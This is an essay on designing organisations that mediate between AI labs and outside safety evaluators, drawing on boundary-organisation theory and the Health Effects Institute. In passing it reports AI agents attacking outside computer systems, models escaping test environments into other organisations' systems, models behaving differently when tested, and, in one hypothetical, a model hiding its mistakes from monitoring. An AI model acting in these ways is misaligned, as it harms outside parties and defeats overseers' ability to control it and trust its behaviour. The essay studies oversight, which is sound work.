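# Designing institutions that sit between AI labs and independent safety researchers

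## Why do AI labs and outside safety researchers need an organisation between them?

AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, that train the most capable AI models. Their staff hold most of the evidence about whether the models are safe. Safety researchers in universities, nonprofits and government agencies could assess that evidence without a stake in the product, but they see little of it. An intermediary is an organisation that works between the labs and independent researchers or the public. Both sides must trust it, or the labs will keep it out and the public will ignore its findings.

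Four terms recur in the field. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its user. A model checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in training. A system card is a document a lab publishes with a new model, describing the tests and their results. A risk report is a longer document in which a lab makes its case about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work.

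### What the labs know and outsiders do not

Anyone with an account can test a released model and read its system card. The lab's own researchers can also use checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and technical documentation, and can talk to the engineers who did the work. Outsiders normally have none of this access, though OpenAI now gives it to some assessors, according to an OpenAI list quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

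Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late and too narrow. A lab's staff may use a model internally long before its public release, and a model that works against its developers could do serious damage in that period. Safety also depends heavily on the lab's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs and how staff respond to an alarm, and testing the model alone cannot reveal these. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

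In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they covertly pursue goals of their own, the trouble arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do its testing inside the labs.

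Outsiders mostly learn of such incidents when a lab chooses to disclose them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Nobody outside the labs can tell whether the list is complete. Sometimes outsiders learn of problems from the press instead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outsiders did not have those warnings when they could have been useful.

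### Why labs do not simply publish everything

Labs have reasonable grounds for not publishing all the information that outside safety researchers need. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. An exact account of how a safeguard fails would also show people how to defeat it, and an exact account of how a lab trained its model would help its competitors.

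A lab could also give either reason to hide an embarrassing result, and a reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph cannot tell whether the reason is honest. Someone outside the lab therefore has to read the paragraph. Anthropic describes roughly this arrangement, in which evaluators get deep access to the confidential material and the public gets the evaluators' evidence and reasoned conclusions.

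An individual academic could in principle do this reading. In practice an organisation is better placed to do it. Outside assessors who work with OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and the more sensitive kinds of access come with strict security measures, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains. An organisation can keep up such arrangements from one model to the next, and it has a reputation to lose if it leaks a secret or flatters a client. The arrangement has a cost, though. Readers who once had to take the lab's word must now take the intermediary's, since they still cannot see the evidence. This only helps if they have better grounds for trusting the intermediary, and most of what follows concerns what those grounds could be. (Sociologists of science have a theory of organisations in this position, which they call boundary organisations.)

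### What outsiders offer

Labs employ many capable safety researchers who know more than any visitor about most technical questions, but they cannot supply a judgement that is independent of the product's success. An employee who concludes that a model should not ship is opposing a launch that colleagues have worked towards for months, and often putting the value of their own shares at risk. OpenAI makes a milder version of this point, writing that outside assessment protects against blind spots and self-confirmation. A second team within the company could find some of the blind spots, but it could do little to reassure a sceptical reader. Anthropic therefore asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

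Outsiders can also improve a lab's work directly. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff tried to retrain it to be highly capable in biology or hacking, to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the large labs have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. Their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. Even in this example, which OpenAI chose to show the practice in a good light, the reviewers could not run the experiment themselves.

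Outside evaluators also need good methods to be useful, and independence does not guarantee that they have them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found open questions about both the state of the science and the independence of evaluators.

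### Four types of intermediary

Governments run some of these bodies. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute, a part of the British government that tests advanced models and studies their risks. OpenAI lists it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among the bodies it works with. Government bodies like these are generally called "AI safety institutes", whatever their official names.

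METR is a nonprofit evaluator that measures what advanced models can do. Over the year to October 2026, it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

Companies in an industry-funded consortium pool money and staff to produce something none of them could credibly produce alone. MLCommons, whose members include Google, Meta and Nvidia, publishes shared benchmarks such as AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots.

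In university partnerships, researchers keep their academic posts while a company supplies money, computing or data. One example is NextGenAI, which OpenAI launched in 2025 with Harvard, MIT, Oxford and other institutions, though it covers much more than safety.

The scheme leaves out some organisations, such as Accenture, an ordinary commercial consultancy that now evaluates Anthropic. The wider term "third-party evaluator" covers any organisation outside a lab that tests the lab's models or reviews its safety claims, whatever the organisation's legal form.

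### Access, money and publication

Anyone who sets up an intermediary, of whatever type, has to decide what it may see, who pays for it, and who controls what it publishes. Labs and evaluators have made different choices and have not always been satisfied with them. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints and, in some cases, versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025 show that assessors needed the company's written approval before publishing their research.

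These factors seem to depend on each other, so a body with poor access may not be able to make up for it with funding free of conflicts of interest. In a hypothetical case, a lab is about to release a model, and a small nonprofit agrees to find out whether the model learned during training to hide its mistakes from the lab's monitoring software.

Suppose first that charitable foundations fund the work and the nonprofit can publish what it likes, but the lab gives it only the final checkpoint. The evidence of a problem is in the training records, so the nonprofit finds nothing. It reports this honestly, but readers wrongly take the report to mean that the model is safe, and they trust it more because the nonprofit is independent.

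A lab can influence a nonprofit that has access to its training records and is free to publish if it supplies most of the nonprofit's budget under a contract renewed each year. Without any censorship, the director may avoid questions that could jeopardise the renewal, and so leave important records unread. Even an accurate favourable report would fail to convince anyone who knew about the contract.

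If foundations pay a nonprofit to examine a lab's records, but the lab has the right to approve what the nonprofit publishes, the nonprofit may find hidden mistakes and the lab can remove the passage about them as confidential. The foundations would then in effect be paying for private consulting for the lab.

### September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, each lab mostly settled these matters privately with each evaluator. Then, in less than three weeks, they became the subject of a chief executive's manifesto and a White House signing ceremony. People have since treated the promises made that month as if they were the same, although they differ in who made them, what form they took, and what they cover.

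In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that labs should slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He proposed three steps and wrote that Anthropic was committing immediately and alone to the first, which does not depend on other parties. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination among governments worldwide.

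That commitment was to give a team of embedded third-party evaluators, such as METR, ongoing and "employee-like" access. Embedded evaluators have staff who work inside the lab for weeks or months, and employee-like access means access to systems, records and staff close to what the lab's own risk assessors have. Amodei said the evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he called on governments to require the same of other labs. The comparison makes the proposal sound somewhat stronger than it is, since bank supervisors have legal authority and Anthropic's evaluators were to enter by invitation.

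In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the invitation itself. He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. His objection shows why a promise that a company can withdraw is a weak basis for embedded evaluators, though it does not show that they would fail.

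Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's proposal on 12 September with a personal public pledge that OpenAI would do as Anthropic had done. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising outside researchers "employee level" access. Elon Musk also responded favourably to the proposal, but did not go as far as a pledge.

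President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives of six companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rather than Altman. Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should run internal controls on what the models can do and how they behave, and keep an internal team to check that those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

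The evaluator clause therefore commits more companies than Amodei's essay did, but to much less. A firm could satisfy it by reviewing a lab's controls once a year and reporting to the board committee, without ever working among the lab's staff or seeing a training record. Amodei (2026) later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the Accord advocated "similar steps", which overstates the similarity. The text also doesn't define who may act as an evaluator, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the gap is real, because two labs could both keep the promise with reviews of very different rigour.

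The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which appeared the day after the signing, welcomed the month's commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the labs' decisions.

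On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and presented them as fulfilling the signed Accord. Mowshowitz thought that claim plausible, but noticed that the company had left out Altman's pledge of 12 September, which the agreements did not meet. The Accord got a timetable only in December, after its signatories met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

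## What is a boundary organisation, and does the idea fit AI?

An auditor that a lab hires under the White House Accord will report to a committee of the lab's own board. If outsiders are to believe the auditor as well, it will have to answer to somebody beyond the lab. Since the late 1990s, sociologists of science and political scientists have developed the theory of boundary organisations to explain bodies in this double position, mostly in environmental policy. A boundary organisation has participants from two social worlds, is accountable to each, and produces things both can use. (A social world is a group of people who do related work and judge it by shared standards, such as academic biologists or members of a legislature.)

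### Boundary work and boundary objects

The theory grew out of an old argument about what separates science from other activities. Philosophers had proposed various tests, such as Karl Popper's rule that data must be able to refute a scientific theory, but by the early 1980s some scholars had given up looking for one that worked. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, pointed out that people still draw the line every day, as when schools teach chemistry but not alchemy. He asked how scientists draw it and what they gain. He used the term boundary work to describe how scientists credit science with selected characteristics to set it apart from a rival, and so win authority, money or freedom from political interference.

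One of Gieryn's examples was John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the late Victorian period and wanted more public support for science. His rivals were the Anglican clergy, who called national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera, and engineers, who had built steam engines and telegraphs with little apparent help from scientists. Tyndall needed a description of science that set it above both. Gieryn concluded that scientists can make science look empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending on which description best supports their claim at the time.

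People in AI safety do boundary work over who counts as "independent". For example, Schellman's chief executive found that the Accord doesn't define an evaluator, and such a definition could include accredited firms but exclude some nonprofits. A lab also does boundary work when it classes a finding as commercially sensitive rather than as a safety matter.

People on different sides of such a line can still work together without agreeing on much. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) studies the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, an heiress and amateur naturalist, founded it in 1908 and wanted a record of California's vanishing wildlife. Her director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for his theories about how the environment limits where species live. The university wanted money and prestige. Backwoods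 trappers wanted cash, and it was hard to stop them from breaking the animals' skulls with clubs.

A well-preserved specimen with a proper label served all of them. Star and Griesemer call this a boundary object, meaning something flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. Grinnell also made collectors follow strict methods for preserving, labelling and note-taking. Amateurs could learn these methods without knowing any evolutionary theory, because the instructions covered only how to do the work.

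A test score can serve a similar purpose in AI. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is, a lab can use it to track its progress, a forecaster can extrapolate from it, and an official can use it to decide which models deserve scrutiny.

Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, describe a sturdier device, the standardised package, which changes how people on both sides work. Staff at the US National Institutes of Health at first negotiated every cooperative research agreement with a private firm from scratch. They eventually wrote a model agreement that later projects could build on. Labs and evaluators mostly still negotiate private terms for each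 pairing. The AI Evaluator Forum might eventually produce a model contract. It began in December 2025 so that evaluation organisations could coordinate on shared standards, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### Guston's three criteria

Boundary objects and standardised packages work only while both sides consent to use them. David Guston, the political scientist who organised the workshop, thought an organisation could make the arrangement more stable if it met three criteria. First, it gives people an opportunity, and sometimes an incentive, to create and use these objects and packages. Second, it includes people from both sides, along with professionals who often mediate between them. Third, it has distinct lines of accountability to each side.

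The accountability criterion comes from principal-agent theory, which economists developed to explain delegation. A principal delegates a task it cannot do itself to an agent. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, uses the example of a patient and a physician. The patient knows less about medicine than the physician, which creates two problems. Before choosing, the patient may be unable to tell a good physician from one who offers a pleasant but useless elixir. This is called hidden information, or adverse selection. Afterwards, the physician may carry out unnecessary procedures for the fee, which is called hidden behaviour, or moral hazard. Principals respond with incentives and monitoring. Fire insurers, for example, investigate fires on insured property so that owners are less tempted to start them.

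Legislators who pay for research know less about it than the researchers do, just as patients know less about medicine than their doctors. In 1884 the geologist John Wesley Powell told a commission of Congress that the law could not directly control scientific work, because researchers had to keep modifying that work. Guston considers this gap in knowledge the central problem of science policy.

A boundary organisation is an agent with two principals. Guston argued that it is stable because it answers to opposed authorities, not because it keeps its distance from everyone with a stake. If it leans towards the politicians, the scientists will object, and vice versa. He compared this to James Madison's idea of setting interests against each other, and pictured the organisation between two slippery slopes, kept from sliding down either by ropes tying it to both.

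### The Office of Technology Assessment

Guston illustrated the claim with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 so that its members would not have to rely on the executive branch for technical expertise. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) explained that the office had to set out several policies and project the consequences of each, rather than recommend one, and that both sides of a debate often quoted the same report. On Guston's account, the staff had to satisfy two parties that could each punish bias, so they negotiated the partisan differences within every study and produced something either party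 could use.

In 1995 a new Republican majority cut off the office's funding, and it closed that September. It had cost $22 million a year and employed fewer than 200 people. Critics complained that its studies were slow, sometimes arriving after Congress had written the relevant law, and that other agencies could do the work. Some of its supporters said the rules that kept the office neutral had also kept it away from most members, so the new committee chairs hardly knew it. That explanation is more awkward for Guston. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," said John Gibbons, who had run the office for 14 years. Bruce Bimber, a scholar of the agency quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), found that its role in making policy was less formalised than the roles of its sibling agencies.

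Guston knew all this when he wrote, and attributed the closure mainly to budget cutting. But he also expected a successful boundary organisation to withstand outside forces, and the office did not. A narrower version of his theory could still hold. The office kept its reputation for neutrality to the end, so answering to two parties may protect a body from bias without protecting it from abolition. The office's two principals were less separate than they looked, since both sat in the Congress that supplied its whole budget, and one election gave one of them control of Congress. An AI intermediary with a balanced board and a single funder would have the same weakness.

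Some people would prefer an institution that doesn't answer to outside parties. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a research institution located away from political capitals, with an irrevocable endowment so that its funder couldn't influence the research. An endowment would have kept the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) open when Congress cut its funding in 1995. But it would give labs no reason to open their records, and nobody would be in a position to object if the institution began studying questions of no use to anyone outside it.

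### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Guston's criteria concern the organisation, while *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines the information it produces. The paper draws on cases including water management in the United States, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. It finds that information tends to affect decisions only if several audiences at once consider it credible, salient and legitimate.

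Information is credible to people who think it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a choice they face and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair and took account of their interests and concerns. Each audience makes these judgements for itself, so a lab's engineers and a consumer group can read the same report and disagree on all three. Most readers cannot check the technical work, so they judge credibility by proxies such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before.

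An assessment needs credibility, salience and legitimacy, and doing well on two of them does not make up for failing on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, had little influence because it addressed questions that its intended audience of governments did not care about. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries began to question the process because it included so few of their scientists. Likewise, a sound evaluation of an AI model has little salience for the release decision if it arrives a week after the release, and little legitimacy for a reader who thinks the lab picked a friendly evaluator.

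Raising one quality can lower another. Cash and colleagues give the example of involving decision makers in the research. They help the experts ask useful questions, which raises salience, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the answers, which lowers credibility. Suppose an evaluator asks the managers who will decide on a model's release which test results would change their minds, then runs those tests. The results will matter to the managers, but a sceptic will say that the lab chose its own tests. If the evaluator excludes the managers, the sceptic may be satisfied, but the managers may ignore the report. But Cash and colleagues also found that involving a wider range of people can make the information more useful and the process fairer at the same time.

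### Are there really two worlds?

Clark Miller, a political scientist at the same workshop, objected that Guston's model assumes two fairly uniform and self-contained domains, science and politics, with a known boundary between them. Miller had studied the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, which governments set up under the 1992 UN climate convention. Its members were supposed to be government representatives with relevant expertise who would supply advice. In practice they behaved more like a legislative subcommittee, asking other bodies for advice, debating its worth and passing on their verdict.

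Much of what these bodies handled could not be divided into a scientific part and a political part. For example, a method for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions depends on what is worth counting as well as how to measure it. Miller called dealing with such mixtures hybrid management. He also thought Guston made these bodies sound too weak, as if they were always seeking approval from their two sides. A body that decides which questions count as scientific has a good deal of power over both sides.

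The abstract of his later article, on the website STS Infrastructures, links the theory's origins to the long-term stability of scientific and political institutions in the United States. AI institutions lack comparable stability. Labs change their commitments within months, and governments rename and repurpose their institutes. People also move between labs and independent research groups. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, came from OpenAI. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release mixes fact and value at least as thoroughly as compiling an emissions inventory does.

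Scholars of international relations later borrowed the concept widely, and *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* criticises them for it. The article argues that the picture of an organisation on a boundary fits international bodies poorly, because scientists, policymakers and other interested parties deal with one another across several social settings. It also finds the assumptions about co-production weak. Co-production is the idea that knowledge and social order shape each other as people create them. Guston was relaxed about politics intruding on science because he expected science to intrude on politics in return, but the article considers politics intruding on science much more likely than the reverse. If the same holds in AI, making an intermediary formally accountable to both sides equally will not stop the stronger party, usually the lab, from influencing it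 in its own favour.

### Three AI bodies against the criteria

In American agricultural extension, one of the workshop's cases, double accountability is written into the job of the county educator, who carries knowledge between university scientists and local farmers. The university employs the educator, and an elected county committee helps set the educator's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing. Each side therefore has a known procedure for holding the educator to account.

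METR clearly meets the first of Guston's criteria, because its time horizon measure and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give labs and outsiders common material to argue over. It partly meets the second, since lab staff answer its questions and provide access while its own researchers do the assessing. It falls short of the county educator on accountability. METR faces real pressure from labs that can stop inviting it in, donors who can stop giving, and other researchers who can criticise its methods, but nobody outside METR has a formal procedure for holding it to account on the public's behalf.

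The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. It is firmly accountable to the British government, but less so to the labs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that a proposed bill to make evaluation mandatory had not passed by early 2026, so the institute still needed the labs' cooperation. In return, it can offer national security information that the labs lack, an advantage of such institutes that CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out. This exchange between two parties that need each other is close to what Guston had in mind. But the government can change the terms by itself, and the institute's mandate shifted twice in its first 15 months.

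The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its member companies fund it, and their representatives sit on its board. It publishes technical reports on safety practice that officials, academics and labs can all use, so it does produce boundary objects. But it is not accountable to anyone outside the industry, so by Guston's third criterion it is not a boundary organisation. Its work is likely to be bland. The Technology Policy Institute says that industry-funded bodies gravitate towards consensus, and a member is unlikely to approve a report that singles it out.

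### The lab is a principal and also the thing examined

In Guston's examples, the agent knows more than the principal, as when a physician understands an illness that the patient does not. A lab is a principal in its relationship with an evaluator, because it chooses the evaluator, gives it access and can end the arrangement. But the lab is also what the evaluator examines, so here the principal knows far more than the agent about the subject.

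This changes the problem of hidden information. A patient who knows little about physicians still wants the best one, whereas a lab can know the evaluators well and prefer a lenient one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies are rushing to sign agreements with "their chosen evaluators", while most of the knowledge needed to design such a system well does not yet exist. They belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation and have a stake in the matter. Even so, a reader of an evaluator's report cannot tell which candidates the lab passed over, or why.

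The problem of hidden behaviour also changes. Principals usually worry that the agent will cut corners, but here the lab, as principal, may also withhold a training record or neglect to mention a failed safeguard, so the agent has to monitor the principal. Employee-like access is meant to allow this, but the lab grants it and can revoke it. The Health Effects Institute, which car makers and their regulator funded jointly to study air pollution, had an easier subject, because researchers can measure exhaust without a car maker's permission.

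Guston's own book suggests a partial solution. Guston observes that organisations are not unitary, and that a principal can strengthen the people inside an agent who share its outlook. The same reasoning can apply to a lab as principal, since its safety staff may welcome an unfavourable finding that its executives would prefer not to hear. The reported dismissal of internal warnings at OpenAI suggests that such divisions exist. An embedded evaluator could give those staff an ally whose career does not depend on the launch. That would put the important boundary inside the company, which supports Miller's objection more than it supports Guston's model.

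### The public has no seat

Accountability to two principals gives no say to a third party that depends on the result. Charles Powers, who helped create the Health Effects Institute, told the workshop that environmental groups, local communities and the car workers' union also needed a role in the institute, and that it took a long time to learn this.

A government institute may not represent the public. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, when ministers changed the British institute's name from "safety" to "security" in 2025, the concerns of civil society groups fell out of its scope, and the people affected had fewer ways to contest its work. METR and the labs can decide between themselves what to test, and most people affected by the decision never learn that there was a choice. Kalkar and colleagues object that current plans for independent verification concentrate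 on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They want the same bodies to be able to examine the systems and applications that other companies build and use. Someone rejected by an automated hiring tool would want very different tests from someone who fears that AI will escape human control.

A single board seat for "the public" would not solve much, because the public is many groups that disagree. But Cash and colleagues warn that efforts to include more groups can reframe an issue until it no longer matters to the people who have to decide. William Clark, another of the workshop's authors, suggested a more modest safeguard, in which people outside the whole structure review whether one of the principals has "stolen the agenda". Such a reviewer could ask an evaluator which tests it considered and dropped, and at whose request.

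### What the theory predicts, and where it stops

The theory implies that a body answering only to AI labs, such as an auditor that reports only to a lab's board committee, would have trouble persuading outsiders even when its work is good. It also implies that a body would be fragile if one side could leave easily, as any lab can when participation is voluntary. Involving more than one lab, signing a long contract or imposing a legal duty would each make leaving harder.

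Clark also reported general agreement at the workshop that good boundary organisations do not tell users what to do with the evidence. An evaluator that follows this advice will report its findings, leave the release decision to the lab, and probably keep its access for longer. But its findings may then have little influence, as Apollo Research feared. An evaluator that declares a model unfit for release may have great influence on that occasion but not be invited back.

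All these expectations rest on fairly thin evidence. Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, found that most of it came from case studies of single local or national efforts, in relatively simple situations in a few European and North American countries. Their study of an international programme on tropical forests identified six kinds of boundary work. Each needed different arrangements, depending largely on whether people wanted the knowledge for general understanding, for one decision maker's choice, or for bargaining among several parties. A published AI evaluation often has to inform both a lab's decision and a political argument about regulation, so a design that suits one purpose may work poorly for the other.

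Guston conceded that nobody had much sense of how far the two sides could mix before it did harm. A lab and an evaluator therefore cannot use the theory to decide how closely their staff should work together, or how much access is enough. The theory's founders also did not have to deal with anything like evaluation awareness, in which a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, whereas measuring the water level in an aquifer does not change it.

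The theory's most serious gap is in how it measures success. Guston and colleagues call a boundary organisation successful if it pleases both sets of principals and remains stable. Powers, who had run such bodies, set a harder standard, that they must put competent truth-seeking above their own survival. None of the three criteria tests for this. A lab that wants to launch a model and a government that wants its country to stay ahead could both be pleased with an evaluator that overlooks a dangerous flaw.

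## What kept the Health Effects Institute credible to both car makers and their regulator?

Powers helped to found the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which had to meet his standard. HEI is a nonprofit in Boston that funds and reviews research on how air pollution affects health. Its core funding comes from vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them. Since 1980 it has published results inconvenient to each, and both still fund it, though no longer in equal shares.

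### Duelling studies

In the late 1970s, EPA and the car industry were fighting over emission limits and the science behind them, including the first studies of carbon monoxide. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that EPA had to ban any new vehicle or part it found to threaten public health, and manufacturers had to show that their products did not. Terry Keating, an EPA official who wrote the account of HEI for Guston and colleagues, thought this put a heavy burden on the companies while giving EPA little reason to trust their research. Greenbaum (2022), HEI's long-serving president, called the studies of that period "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*.

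Each side needed research that the other would believe. Manufacturers could not meet their new obligation with studies that EPA dismissed, and EPA could expect a fight over any limit if the industry rejected the research behind it. Powers was then the chief environmental officer of Cummins, an engine maker. He and Michael Walsh, who ran EPA's vehicle pollution office, spent the next two years promoting a joint institute to the heads of the big car companies and to EPA's leadership. The companies had a practical reason to agree because the 1977 law had made the existing arrangement expensive.

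### What each part of the design protects against

EPA and the industry each paid about $3 million a year. This balanced funding was meant to stop either side from buying the results or being suspected of it. Each side keeps its own interests but has a reason to object if HEI favours the other. By 1986, 24 vehicle and engine makers shared the industry's half, so no single company could do much damage by leaving. But the founders made the mistake of including no provision for raising the contributions. Two decades later HEI was still working with about $6 million a year, worth roughly half its original value after inflation.

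HEI has an independent board because balanced funding does not settle who runs the institute, and it does not help with a question that both funders would rather avoid. The sponsors approve the board's members, so either side can keep out a partisan, but no member can be affiliated with a sponsor. Once approved, the board acts on its own and appoints the scientific committees without the sponsors' involvement. The founders also chose people with reputations to lose. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired the board until 2001, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs were early members.

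A funder could still influence the findings by picking the scientists. At HEI, a research committee runs the selection instead. The sponsors and others suggest questions for a plan that HEI renews every five years. The committee then sets the priorities and invites proposals. Outside experts score the proposals, the committee recommends the best, and the board approves the selection. HEI funds the research through contracts, which give it more control over the work than ordinary grants would. Committee members and staff follow each study, and outside auditors inspect studies that involve human subjects or are likely to affect regulation, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025).

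Most of HEI's design protects research from the funders, but it also guards against HEI's own attachment to work it has commissioned. The research committee picks a study and guides it for several years, so its members may be reluctant to conclude that it was not worth funding. A separate review committee, which had no part in choosing the study, therefore judges the final report. It takes comments from outside reviewers, asks for revisions, and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes this commentary with the report, so readers who cannot judge the statistics themselves can see how critical experts assessed them.

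HEI's publication rules prevent sponsors from suppressing unfavorable results and researchers from reporting only the analyses that found an effect. Its researchers may publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they performed, and HEI publishes the results whether or not they show harm. HEI also tries to make the underlying data available, except where this would expose personal information.

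Finally, HEI takes no policy positions. Greenbaum explained that the board feared people might read any later result as a defence of what HEI had already recommended. The drawback is that HEI can publish evidence that a pollutant is dangerous at legal levels but cannot call for a lower limit.

### What outside reviewers found

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined HEI after six years. Its report, *Air Quality Standards* (1986), said that officials at EPA and in the industry both found HEI's work credible, objective and of high quality. Because the industry matched EPA's money, EPA got two dollars' worth of research for each dollar it spent. GAO found no reason to stop the federal funding.

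The same review shows how slow HEI was. It had 49 research projects worth $15 million and had completed only four, though it expected to report on 28 more by the end of the year. With so little work finished, the officials who praised HEI must have been judging its people and procedures as much as its results. EPA rated at least 44 percent of the research as highly relevant to current policy, so up to 56 percent may have been less relevant. GAO recommended a more open dialogue between EPA and HEI.

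In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found much the same problem. According to Keating's account, its reviewers thought HEI's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. In the terms that Cash and colleagues later used, HEI had achieved credibility but lost some salience. The two were probably connected, because scientists who keep their distance from funders also hear less about which decisions are coming and when.

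The Academy's reviewers advised HEI to improve its relations with sponsors, write a strategic plan, diversify its research, and look for money outside the car industry. They also advised it to insist less on balanced funding, so they evidently did not think its credibility depended on equal shares. HEI responded by enlarging its board, recruiting more sponsors and studying pollution from sources other than vehicles. It also began to reanalyse other researchers' data, which soon led to the most contentious job in its history.

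### The Six Cities reanalysis

Two studies had followed large groups of Americans for years in cities with different levels of air pollution. Harvard researchers reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26 percent higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted of their six cities, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. The other study used American Cancer Society records on more than 550,000 people and found a 17 percent difference in death rates between the most and least polluted cities. EPA relied heavily on both studies in 1997 when it set strict new limits on fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across). Steven Milloy, a critic of the limits, wrote in Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science* that EPA estimated the limits would cost $8 billion a year and that some economists put the figure above $100 billion.

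Only the original researchers had analysed the data. Industry groups and members of Congress doubted the findings and wanted an independent check, but the files held medical and personal details about the participants.

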